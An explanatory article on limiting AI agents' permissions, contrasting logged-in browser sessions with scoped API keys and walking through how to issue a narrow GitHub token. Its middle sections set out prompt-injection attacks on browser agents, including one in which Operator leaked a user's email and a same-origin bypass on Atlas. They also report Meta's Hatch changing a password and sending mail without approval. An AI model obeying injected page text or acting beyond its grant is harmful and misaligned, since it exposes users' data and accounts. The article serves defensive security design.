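# Limiting what an AI agent can do: browser sessions compared with scoped API keys

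## What it means to give an agent permission

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in other software, such as answering messages, editing files or placing orders. To do this for someone, it needs access to that person's accounts, and there are two common ways to provide it. A browser agent operates websites as a person does, by reading pages, clicking and typing, usually in a browser where the user has already logged in. An agent can instead use a service's API (application programming interface), which lets programs request named operations without using web pages.

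Whoever sets up an agent gives it a grant, which is everything the agent may do, on which resources and for how long. An agent can post a comment or make a purchase with either an API key or a logged-in browser. The key can often limit it to a few operations on a few resources, while the browser usually lets it do everything its user may do on the site. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for all the harm that a hijacked or mistaken agent could do with its access. A good grant keeps the blast radius small and still lets the agent finish the job.

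### Identity and permission

A service that receives a request has to establish who is asking (authentication), and then decide whether that person may have what they ask for (authorisation). A credential is any data that proves a right of access, such as a password or a key.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper on controlling access to shared computers, uses an airline to illustrate the difference between identity and permission. A reservation agent may make bookings, and may cancel them if he can supply the passenger's name. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might deny the reservation agent that list so that a police request for it goes to a manager of the right rank. Both employees can prove who they are, but that does not determine who should get the list. Likewise, evidence that an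 AI agent works for a particular user does not establish which of that user's powers it should have.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. They recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when nobody is attacking. It also shortens the investigation afterwards. If a passenger list leaks, the airline has to question only the people who could print one.

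Two more of their principles bear on agents. The first is to deny access by default and list what the program may do. A forgotten permission is noticed quickly because the task fails, while a forgotten prohibition may not be noticed until the program does the forbidden thing. The second, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object and suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a grant that breaks one may still be acceptable if somebody has thought about why.

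### One request by each route

Two small tasks illustrate the comparison. In Task A, an agent reads the issues in one code repository and posts one comment. A repository stores a project's code, and its issues are discussion threads where people report bugs and request changes. In Task B, an agent buys one coffee maker, once, for at most $50.

Suppose the agent in Task A has read the issues and is about to post its comment. On the browser route the sequence starts earlier, when the user logs in with a password. The server checks the password and replies with a short string for the browser to keep. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the internet standard for cookies, gives the example of a session identifier named SID with the value `31d4d96e407aad42`. The server sends it in a header called Set-Cookie, and the browser returns it in a header called Cookie with each later request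 to that site. This is a session cookie, the credential that a browser stores after login and sends automatically. The string itself usually lists no permissions. The server uses it to look up the session and so to find out whose it is. (A replacement for Barth's text, which keeps both headers, won approval in December 2025, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), a notice from the steering group for internet standards.)

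The agent now opens the issue page. The browser requests it with the cookie attached, and the server sends the page back. The agent reads it, types a reply and clicks the button that posts it. The browser sends another request with the cookie, and the server finds the session, checks that its owner may comment, and publishes the text. The agent never needs to handle the cookie itself. If it had clicked the button that closes the issue, or opened the repository's settings, the browser would have attached the same cookie, and the server would have checked only whether the user was allowed to do that. The repository's owner nearly always has that permission. Some sites ask for the password again before a drastic step, which helps a little.

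To give an agent access through an API, the user first creates a key, a long secret string, in the service's settings. If the service allows it, the user also gives the key a scope, which is a named limit such as "read issues in this repository". The agent's program then sends a request containing the key, an operation (create a comment), a resource (one issue in one repository) and the text of the comment. The service looks up the key's owner and scope and checks that both allow the comment. If the agent uses the same key to request the deletion of the repository, the service refuses because the scope doesn't cover deletion, even though the owner could delete the repository himself.

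The service checks every request, whether it comes through a browser session or an API key, so complete mediation holds for both. With an API key, the service can also check the request against the key's scope, but only if somebody defined that scope when creating the key. An unscoped key lacks this second check, which makes it little better than a password.

The cookie standard also uses the word "scope", but in a different sense. Barth uses it to mean how long the browser should keep returning the cookie, to which servers, and over which kinds of connection. A cookie can also be confined to certain paths on a site. The standard has no attribute for an operation, a price or a quantity, so it provides no way to limit a shop's cookie to the purchase of one coffee maker.

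### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A session cookie carries ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if it "deems the person worthy". With a key ring, by contrast, a person has to pick a key, and the choice ties the act to a purpose. Barth's standard classes cookies as ambient authority because the page address identifies what the request is for, while the cookie separately supplies the permission.

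*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the danger of that separation with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

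The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on his behalf. A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its legitimate rights by somebody who lacks them. The same thing can happen to people. For example, a tenant might hand a building's caretaker a parcel marked "flat 12" and ask him to leave it inside. The tenant has no right to enter flat 12, but the caretaker has a master key and relies on the label to decide where to go.

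Hardy's account is useful because it shows how badly the obvious repairs worked. Making the compiler refuse file names in the system directory would have blocked users who had legitimate reasons to write there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and a list of them all would have needed constant upkeep. The code had been correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Tymshare then gave programs a way to state which of two authorities they were using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are credentials that both identify a single resource and authorise its use. Under that system, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

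Keys alone do not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every key it has until one works can be confused much as before. Something similar can happen to an agent whose software holds several API keys and attaches whichever one fits the request. Most of the protection then comes from each key's narrow scope rather than from the use of keys itself.

### Other sites and other people's words

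The strong boundary in a browser separates websites from each other. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so `http://example.com` and `https://example.com` are different origins. The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin reading another origin's content. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in a university security textbook, gives the example of a user who has a malicious site and Gmail open together, where the malicious site must not get at the mail. The policy restricts sending much less than reading. W3C's *Same-Origin Policy* notes that a ban on sending anything across origins would ban ordinary links, and there would be no web. This leaves room for cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one site causes the browser to send a request to another with the user's cookie attached. Browsers now withhold cookies from many such requests.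 Neither protection does much to limit a browser agent, because the agent works from outside the pages. Like its user, it can read a message in one tab and type into another without any script crossing an origin.

Prompt injection exploits this through text in a page, message or file that an agent treats as an instruction although its user did not write it. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one run of text, no part of which is certain to be obeyed or ignored. In Task A, a stranger could open an issue and include an instruction for any assistant handling the thread to first add a certain account as an administrator. An agent working in the owner's browser would be able to follow this instruction, but if the agent had a key that covered only issues, the service would refuse the request. As in Hardy's example, authority comes from one party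 and the choice of target from another. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a security software vendor, draws the same parallel. Misleading Hardy's compiler took a customer who knew the name of a particular file, whereas anyone who can get a sentence onto a page an agent will read can mislead the agent in plain English.

### The smallest grant for each task

A grant is fully described by which action it allows, on which resource, within what limit, for how long, and how many times. The smallest grant for each of the two tasks is as follows.

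| | Task A: one comment | Task B: one coffee maker |
|---|---|---|
| Which action? | Read issues; post a comment | Place an order |
| On which resource? | The issues of one repository | One coffee maker, from one shop, to the user's usual address, with one payment method |
| Within what limit? | Text only | At most $50 in total, with tax and delivery |
| For how long? | An hour | Today |
| How many times? | Reading as often as needed; posting once | Once |

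The hour and the day are judgements, and a user might reasonably choose others. The agent may not do anything the table leaves out, so the table needs no line forbidding changes to the code or to the delivery address.

The answers depend on each other, as Task B shows best. An agent with a $50 limit per order but no limit on the number of orders could place ten orders at $49 each and spend $490. If only the number of orders is limited, the agent could still buy one very expensive coffee maker. Limiting the number also prevents accidental duplicates when the shop's reply gets lost and the agent orders again because it thinks the first order failed. Whoever keeps the count therefore has to count orders actually placed, which the agent may not be able to see.

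The resource matters most in Task A. Anyone who can see the comment can normally also see the repository's issues, so an agent that has read only those issues has little to reveal. If it can also read a private repository, a single comment can publish something secret. Even an agent that keeps to every term of the grant in the Task A column can post something rude or wrong.

Limits on time and number of uses are old ideas in access control. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords with an expiry date or a usage count, to limit how long a stolen one stays useful. They also imagine a file that opens only on weekdays between nine and four. Browser sessions tend to have looser limits. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier, which is much longer than a ten-minute task needs.

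The table restrains nothing until an enforcement point, a component that can check an action and refuse it, applies it to what the agent does. That component may be the agent program, the browser, a proxy (a relay that the agent's traffic passes through) or the service itself, and they do not all have the same information. For example, a shop's server receives an order and its total, while a program that tracks the agent's mouse detects a click at some position on the screen and has to infer that the click spends money. The difference between what a rule is about and what the enforcement point can observe is called the semantic gap. Where no component can close this gap, the user may have to do so through per-action approval, which requires a person to confirm a particular action before the agent carries it out.

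## Why a logged-in browser session is hard to narrow

Task A requires permission for only two operations on the issues of one repository. An agent in its user's logged-in browser has far more access than that, and the excess is hard to remove for five reasons, which involve the cookie, the website, the click, the number of routes to any page, and the text the agent reads as it works.

### The cookie carries all of the user's rights

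The cookie that lets an agent post the comment in Task A would also let it delete the repository, if the user has permission to delete it. The user can't hand over only part of the session, because the cookie is a single string that the server either accepts or rejects.

Vendors of agentic browsers, which are browsers with an AI agent built in, offer the agent's use of logged-in sessions as a convenience. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, as clicking and typing inside the user's browser "just as you would". Nobody has to create a key, and the agent can work on any site where the user has an account. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how these browsers automatically reuse the user's cookies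 for requests that the agent starts. The same cookie provides both the convenience and the excess rights, so a vendor can't easily remove the excess rights without losing the convenience.

### The site cannot tell the agent from the user

A website could impose stricter rules on agents if it could distinguish their requests from the user's. An API key can make this possible because the account owner can create one for a particular program. In a browser session, a request to close an issue carries the same cookie whether the user or the agent pressed the button, and the site usually has little other information to distinguish them. It therefore can't refuse the agent something that it would allow the user. For the same reason, the site's log lists the agent's unwanted changes under the account owner's name.

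Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher's account of attacks on an OpenAI browser agent, raises the idea of labeling AI agents in the User-Agent header, which browsers use to send their name and version. A hostile visitor would leave the label out, but it could still help a user restrain their own agent if the browser writes the header and the model can't change it. Each site would then need separate rules for agents, and some shops might turn them away.

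### A click has no fixed meaning

If neither the cookie nor the site can restrict the agent, a checker between the agent and the page could inspect each click. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on confining browser agents, explains why such checks fail.

A browser agent works in a loop. Its software captures the page, as a screenshot or as the DOM (the browser's structured model of the page), and passes it to the language model. The model chooses an action from a short list, such as click, type, scroll or open an address, and adds a position or an element number. The software carries out the action and captures the page again. These actions are not defined in terms of emails or orders, so a checker that receives only the actions can distinguish a click that opens an email from one that deletes it only by the position or element number.

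Meng and colleagues imagine a rule that lets the agent click only at (246, 1023). That point holds a different button on another site, or on the same site after the window changes size or a new message pushes the list down. A rule like "do not delete" is meant to protect emails, but the checker can compare it only with click positions. This mismatch is the semantic gap, and it is much smaller in most software. To delete a file, a program has to call the operating system, and the call specifies both the operation and the file. An API request does much the same, so a rule about deletion can be checked against it.

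The checker often can't identify an action from a button's label, because "Confirm" could post a comment or delete a repository, and many buttons show only an icon. The page can also change between the check and the click, a weakness that security engineers call "time of check to time of use". Anyone who controls part of the page may be able to make a reasonable-looking step trigger a different action. To enforce the $50 limit in Task B, the checker has to find the final total among all the prices on the screen, make sure it includes tax and delivery, and recognise which click places the order. Some shops take an order from the product page with a single click. Meng and colleagues instead check the requests that the browser sends to the site, which identify an operation.

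### Many paths lead to the same page

A rule about addresses can be bypassed, even though it looks easier to enforce than a rule about clicks. In preliminary experiments with browser-use, a framework for building browser agents, Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site. The rule covered only the tool that opens an address, so the agent used its other tools to search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

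Nobody can list every sequence of actions that leads to a given page. The browser could instead block all requests to the site, whichever action caused them, which would have prevented this detour. That doesn't help when the task requires the site, because the site also has many ways to reach the same result. On GitHub, for example, a maintainer can close an issue by clicking a button under the comment box or by merging a code change whose description says it fixes the issue.

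Data can also leave a browser session in many ways. Trail of Bits got information past browsers' restrictions by putting it into search queries and into lookups of invalid addresses under approved domains. A list of approved sites stops the agent from visiting the attacker's page, but the attacker may be able to get the data without that visit.

### The agent reads strangers' text while logged in elsewhere

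Following the programmer Simon Willison, Meng and colleagues say an agent is easy to exploit when it can reach sensitive material, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An agent in a logged-in browser meets all three conditions just by being able to view and operate pages.

Trail of Bits offers a more detailed map. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones, which are areas that data should not cross between without a check:

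- The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state.
- Third-party servers run the language model, so whatever enters the chat usually ends up there as well.
- Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each of them a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is everything else, including pages that attackers control.

Data can cross these boundaries in four ways. Outside text can enter the chat, as can private data from a logged-in site, and the contents of the chat can alter a site or leave in an outgoing request. A vendor can't forbid any of these outright, because each is part of an ordinary task such as summarising a page, reading an inbox, filling in a form or opening a link. The danger comes from combining them. An injected instruction plus an outgoing request can leak the conversation. If the agent can also fetch private data, the same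 attack can reach any site where the user is logged in.

Trail of Bits demonstrated several of these combinations on real products, which it didn't name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one, a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, and the agent silently logged the user in to an account belonging to the attacker, where the user might then enter private information. In another, the user asked for a summary, and a direct message on Instagram led the agent to collect contact names or snippets of other messages. The attacker's text and the victim's data were on the same site, so the boundary between origins didn't separate them. The same is true of Task A whenever strangers can write in the issues.

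Trail of Bits' long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the chat. With no origins on the list, the agent could make requests freely. With one, it could contact only that origin, and with two or more it could make no requests at all, since nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. An agent that had read a GitHub issue could then not open a page on another site, and an agent could not compare coffee makers at two shops. In the Instagram attack, the agent could still have sent out the stolen names through Instagram's own chat. The firm says the idea needs further research.

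### The attack on Operator

All five causes appear in one documented attack on Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI offered as a research preview. Users could log in to their accounts in Operator's browser, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published the attack in February 2025. He carried it out on his own accounts, using test data.

The user gave Operator a link to a GitHub issue and, in some runs, asked it to investigate. The issue contained instructions that a stranger could have written, since most public projects accept issues from anyone. Operator treated the instructions as part of its task, and the browser it read them in was also logged in to Hacker News.

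The issue linked to a page on Rehberger's server and presented it as a tool for the task. Operator clicked the link, then went to the user's account settings on Hacker News. Meng and colleagues tried the rule against direct navigation to stop this attack, but an agent can get round that rule with a search, so the number of available paths matters.

Investigating a GitHub issue requires nothing from Hacker News, but the session cookie opened the Hacker News settings page as readily as any other page. The settings page held an email address that other users could not view. The site could not reliably distinguish the agent's requests from the account owner's, so it could not block the agent from the page without also blocking the owner.

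Operator copied the address, returned to Rehberger's page and put the text into a box. The page sent whatever appeared in the box to his server without waiting for anyone to press a button. Typing is harmless on most pages, but here it sent the address to Rehberger, so the semantic gap applies to keystrokes as well as clicks.

OpenAI had built safeguards into Operator. It sometimes told the user to watch what it was doing, asked a question in the chat before acting, or paused with a separate dialogue, typically when it moved between sites. As Willison (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Operator*, the weakness was that the agent tended to ask before it submitted a form, and this page had no submission step. The safeguards worked better when Rehberger tried to make Operator press "Update" buttons. Those attempts generally failed and produced a request for confirmation. Early in his tests, Operator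 once changed his GitHub status without asking, but he could not reproduce this.

The demonstration did not always work, and its success depended partly on how the user phrased the request. Variants worked on other sites, including Booking.com, where Operator gave away an address and a phone number. Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two of those weeks and then stopped, and he did not know what OpenAI had changed. The fix blocked this scenario without reducing what Operator could do in the accounts where its user had logged in.

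### Seven agentic browsers compared

One attack on one early product may not represent the others. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 to learn what happens to the boundary between websites once an agent can read and act on pages.

The researchers built small test pages about a person named Alice and put them on two domains. Some pages contained an iframe, which displays a second page inside the first and is often used for advertisements. The researchers wrote on the outer page that Alice liked cats and on the inner page that she liked horses, then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the inner page. They counted a behaviour as present if they observed it once, and they repeated a failed request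 at least three times in fresh chats.

| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Followed instructions written on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
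| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

All the agents worked with pages loaded with the user's own cookies, although Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the researchers switched it to a logged-in setting. The designs otherwise differed widely. Firefox gave its agent very little access. When the user pressed a button to summarise a page, Firefox wrote a visible prompt containing the outer page's text but not the frames. Claude for Chrome was an extension with permission to access every domain, and it was the only agent to run its own JavaScript in a page. Both it and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a password that the screen showed only as dots.

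Four of the agents could be used to bypass the same-origin policy: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet. Each could read a frame from another site and type into a page. An attacker who controlled one of these agents could make it read content that the attacker's own script is blocked from reading, then enter that content in a form that sends it to the attacker.

The researchers completed this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a simplified injection and a frame from another domain. Atlas summarised both and typed the summary into a text box, which automatically sent it to a server standing in for the attacker's. The attack also worked in reverse, where the embedded frame took content from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because many ordinary pages carry third-party advertisements. The first version requires a sensitive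 site to let other sites embed it with the user's cookies, which modern sites and browsers generally prevent.

This demonstration showed that the path exists from end to end, but not that Atlas would fall for a well-disguised injection, since the researchers did not try to write one. The last column of the table also needs careful reading, because in that test the user had asked the agent to take any actions the page specified, so an agent that complied was also obeying its user. A refusal is weak evidence too, because a more skilful instruction might have succeeded.

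Two products changed during the research. Gemini could not enter text at all until Google released a feature called Auto Browse in late January 2026, which put Chrome among the four. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included the contents of frames in its summaries, but later it consistently left them out. This made the researchers suspect that the model's training, rather than the browser's design, was keeping the contents out. The table therefore describes versions from early 2026. Google has also described limits on the origins that Chrome's agent may reach. The test pages and prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the tests on a current version.

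### Errors without an attacker

An agent with more access than it needs can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. In 2026 Meta had its employees test Hatch, a personal agent that could browse websites, read email and shop. The Information first reported the tests in *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming 'Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue*, and other outlets relayed the incidents. Kumari reports in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* that Hatch entered an employee's Gmail account and then changed the password of his account on a health-tracking website without his consent. Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent found it changing passwords* (2026) adds that Hatch sent an email without getting its user's approval, as it had been told to do. It also moved a tester's travel points into a hotel company's account instead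 of booking a room.

A narrower grant would probably have prevented all three. An agent that may read mail but not send it cannot send an unapproved message, even if it misunderstands the user. The user who asked to approve the email first had stated a good rule, but only as an instruction to the agent, and no enforcement point applied it. The password case also suggests that access to one mailbox can amount to access to accounts the user never mentioned, because many sites let anyone who can open the user's inbox reset a password. Neither report says that Hatch used a reset link, though Meta has since put such links in a separate vault.

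Two other incidents fit less well. Hatch told an employee to place an order on a scam website, which would have been bad advice whatever permissions Hatch had. Hatch also revealed a password after Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, emailed the account it was using. He was a tester playing the part of an attacker.

These are second-hand accounts of internal tests, and Kumari doesn't say how many tasks went well, so we can't calculate an error rate. Meta built what The Information called a "hard gate", which makes the agent stop for approval before certain sensitive actions. Shopifreaks reports that the incidents happened before the gate existed. On September 8, 2026, Meta released a personal agent named Muse. It appears to be Hatch under a new name, since an image address in Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) still contains the old name. Meta's *Introducing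 Muse* (2026) says that users choose how much access the agent gets to each service, including whether it can send mail or only read it. AI Central's newsletter article *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* cites a Reuters report that testers still encountered errors in launch week, including an agent that bypassed its guardrails and exposed private photos.

### Whether injection has to succeed first

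Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven vendors. They say Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper went to press. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The implied argument is that an agent's access does no harm until someone takes control of the agent, so the injection is the flaw to fix.

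The reply is correct about the attack on Atlas, and defences against injection have some effect. Three of the four agents with the necessary access refused the instructions on the test page, and OpenAI stopped Rehberger's scenario. But the same-origin policy used to hold regardless of what a page contained. In these products, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner put it, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI considers firm guarantees against injection "challenging" and expects the problem to take years of work.

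Even a small failure rate adds up over repeated attempts. If each injection attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an agent that meets a hundred of them has a 63 percent chance of obeying at least one. Attackers can also improve their text between attempts, as Rehberger did. When an injection succeeds, the agent's rights determine how much damage it can do.

Some harm requires no injection, as with Hatch's misdirected travel points. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe another example, which they call chat memory poisoning. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine what they had read on different sites in earlier chats. If a user once visited a fake bank page with a false telephone number, the agent might later repeat that number when he asks how to reach his bank, even though the page contained no instructions. The researchers used Alice's animals to show that the agents mixed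 information in this way, but they did not carry out the bank example.

Their paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner only advise caution in a Q&A for the public, updated in April 2026, most of all with Claude for Chrome because it can run code in pages. OpenAI advises using Atlas logged out where possible. That removes the session cookie, and with it the rights that an attacker could exploit or the agent could misuse by mistake, but a logged-out agent can't post the comment in Task A.

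## How to issue a scoped API key to an agent

A scoped API key can let an agent post the comment in Task A without giving it access to the rest of its owner's account. The user issuing the key decides whose identity it carries, which resources and operations it covers, how long it lasts and where it works. Services vary a good deal in how many of these choices they offer. The user then has to store the key safely and keep a record of its use.

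Some services let users create keys on a settings page. Many others use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without giving it a password. The program sends the user to an authorisation server, which lists the requested scopes for the user to approve. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token, which the program sends with each API request. For granting access, a token serves the same purpose as a key, and GitHub calls its keys tokens too.

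### Give the agent its own identity

*Securing non-human identities*, a post by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, compares an agent's identity to a traveller, its key to a passport and its permissions to a visa. An agent with a key from its owner's account travels on the owner's passport, so the service records everything it does under the owner's name. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named person responsible for it and a written statement of its purpose. That person can then shut down one agent without disrupting anything else. When several agents share a key, nobody can tell which one caused a problem, and revoking the key stops them all.

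A separate identity for the agent takes time to set up, so for a single comment a short-lived token from the owner's own account is reasonable. For a long-lived integration, GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends a GitHub App, which is a registered program with its own name and permissions. A second ordinary account, invited to the repository as a collaborator, would need one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens, because the newer "fine-grained" tokens can't contribute to a repository where the account is only a collaborator. If the account belongs to no other repository, a classic token can't reach anyone else's private work, but its `repo` scope covers the code as well as the issues.

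Sometimes a service needs to know both which agent acted and for whom. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard also known as RFC 8693, provides a way to record both. The agent's program sends the authorisation server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server checks them and issues a new token, whose contents might look like this:

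```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "issue-agent" },
  "aud": "issue-service",
  "scope": "issues:read comments:create"
}
```

The `sub` field names the user whose rights apply, `act` names the agent using them, and `aud` (audience) names the service that should accept the token. Without the `act` field, the service couldn't distinguish the agent from Maria. The standard calls that impersonation, and calls the version with both names delegation. Delegation makes the agent's actions traceable, but the new token is narrower than Maria's only if the authorisation server issues fewer scopes, which the standard allows but doesn't require.

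### Choose the resources and operations

A new key should start with no permissions, and the person issuing it should add only what the task needs. GitHub limits a fine-grained token to the resources of one owner, either a person or an organisation, and then lets the user select individual repositories. An agent that answers issues in ten repositories could have one token for all of them or a token for each. With ten tokens, a leak of one exposes only one repository, but somebody has to track and renew them all, and GitHub allows each user only 50. A single token is easier to justify when all ten repositories are public than when some are private.

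Operations are harder to choose because each service defines its own. An OAuth scope is a string, such as `issues:read`, and the service decides whether it covers one operation or a hundred. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it explained that its `repo` scope gives broad access to all the data in every private repository the user can reach. The newer tokens replaced such scopes with more than 50 permissions, each of which the user can set to no access, read, or read and write.

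Cloud services allow finer control. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a role's policy lists the permitted operations and resources and can attach conditions to them. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guide for people who build agents, suggests conditions on the region, the time, the network a request comes from, and the tags on a resource. An agent that summarises sales reports could have permission to read files in one folder, from the company's own network, until six this evening. AWS recommends putting broad limits on the role and narrower ones on the temporary credentials for each task. It also recommends a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do even if somebody (or the agent) later edits the policy.

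When nobody knows which operations a task needs, a trial run can help. AWS has a tool that reads the log of what a role has done and drafts a policy to match. Someone still has to review the draft, because the log includes any operations the agent performed by mistake and omits operations it needs only once a year.

Microsoft suggests separate roles for reading and writing. In Task A, the agent could read the issues with a read-only token and draft its reply. A small piece of ordinary code could then post the reply with a second token. This takes more work to build, but the agent has no write access while reading strangers' text.

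An agent's permissions tend to grow over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its task looks read-only. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants broader access than necessary and never revisits the decision. AWS warns against adding a permission whenever the agent reports an access error without first asking whether the agent should have attempted that operation.

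### Set an expiry and restrict where the key works

GitHub's fine-grained tokens can last from one day to 366 days, or indefinitely if the organisation allows it. AWS recommends credentials that last between 15 and 60 minutes. Short-lived credentials suit a single task, but a job that runs every night needs access that can be renewed without a person. Microsoft keeps the agent's identity permanent and makes its permissions temporary, so the agent's program fetches a new token for each run. OAuth can do something similar with a refresh token, a long-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The refresh token needs at least as much protection as a long-lived key.

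Most keys are bearer credentials, so anyone who holds one can use it. A service can make a stolen key less useful by accepting it only from certain network addresses. This restriction suits an agent on a company server better than one on a laptop that moves between networks.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works on any network. The agent's program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for an access token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. For each API request, the program then signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match.

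Someone who copies the token from a log therefore can't use it without the private key. But an attacker who controls the agent's program can still make it sign requests. The signature also doesn't cover the request body, which in Task A is the text of the comment. The service has to support the standard too, and GitHub's form for creating a personal token has no field for a network address or a public key.

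### Keep the key away from the model

The model doesn't need the key. It can produce a structured request, such as "post this text on issue 12", and ordinary code in the agent program can fetch the key, attach it and send the request. The model then receives only the result, and an injected instruction can't make it reveal a key that was never in its context.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks mishandled tokens and exposed secrets first among the risks of agent tool connections. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports OWASP's warning that attackers can often use prompt injection to retrieve secrets from a model's memory. Pasting a key into the chat, or into the standing instructions that a model receives with every task, exposes it to this attack.

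Many programs read their keys from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the key out of the prompt and is often enough for an agent that can only call a fixed list of tools. An agent that can run commands may be able to print the variables, so its key belongs in a separate process, such as a proxy that runs under an account the agent can't access and adds the key to outgoing requests.

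Under either arrangement, a hijacked model can still send the program requests to use the key. The proxy can also block operations outside the task, which helps when the service offers no suitable scope.

### Record what the agent does

A useful log entry identifies the agent, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the time and the user it acted for. Microsoft's list of fields also includes an identifier that links the agent's request to the resulting entries in other systems. A log of only the model's replies looks complete but is no use in an investigation, because the replies may omit actions or describe them wrongly.

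The service's log is better evidence of what happened, since a hijacked agent can't easily change it. The agent program's log is better for working out why, because it can include the page or message the model had just read. Whoever runs the agent should also practise revoking its key before an emergency, and confirm that the service then refuses requests made with that key.

### The GitHub token for Task A

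The owner of the repository can create the token for Task A with these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Resource owner | The account that owns the repository |
| Repository access | Only the one repository |
| Issues permission | Read and write |
| Other permissions | None beyond the basic metadata that GitHub includes |
| Expiration | One day |

GitHub also accepts a link that fills in much of the form, which is convenient for someone who sets up the same agent for several people. For this task, the link's parameters would be:

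```text
name=issue-reply&target_name=OWNER&expires_in=1&issues=write
```

`issues=read` is unnecessary because write access includes it. GitHub lists no parameter for the repository, so each person still has to select it by hand, and a hurried user could easily select all repositories.

The token can't change the code, add an administrator or open another private repository. It still allows much more than one comment, because GitHub offers the Issues permission only as read or write. Provided that the owner could do the same things, the agent could use the token to:

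- post any number of comments, on any issue in the repository;
- edit or delete existing comments, including other people's;
- open new issues, and rewrite, close, reopen or lock existing ones;
- change labels, milestones and the people assigned to an issue; and
- read every public repository on GitHub, which all of GitHub's tokens can do.

Most of these changes are easy to undo, but an agent that deleted a long discussion would do lasting harm. Access to public repositories reveals nothing secret, but it gives the agent many more places to encounter an injected instruction. The token also lasts a day, while the grant in Task A was for an hour, though the owner can delete the token as soon as the comment appears. A GitHub App is closer to the intended grant because the tokens it uses to work in a repository expire after an hour, but it has the same Issues permission.

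To restrict the agent to a single comment, the owner has to enforce the remaining limits outside the token's permissions. The agent program could give the model one tool that reads issues and another that posts a comment on a particular issue, then disable the second tool after it succeeds once. GitHub would still accept the other operations the token permits from anyone who stole it.

### GitLab's tokens compared

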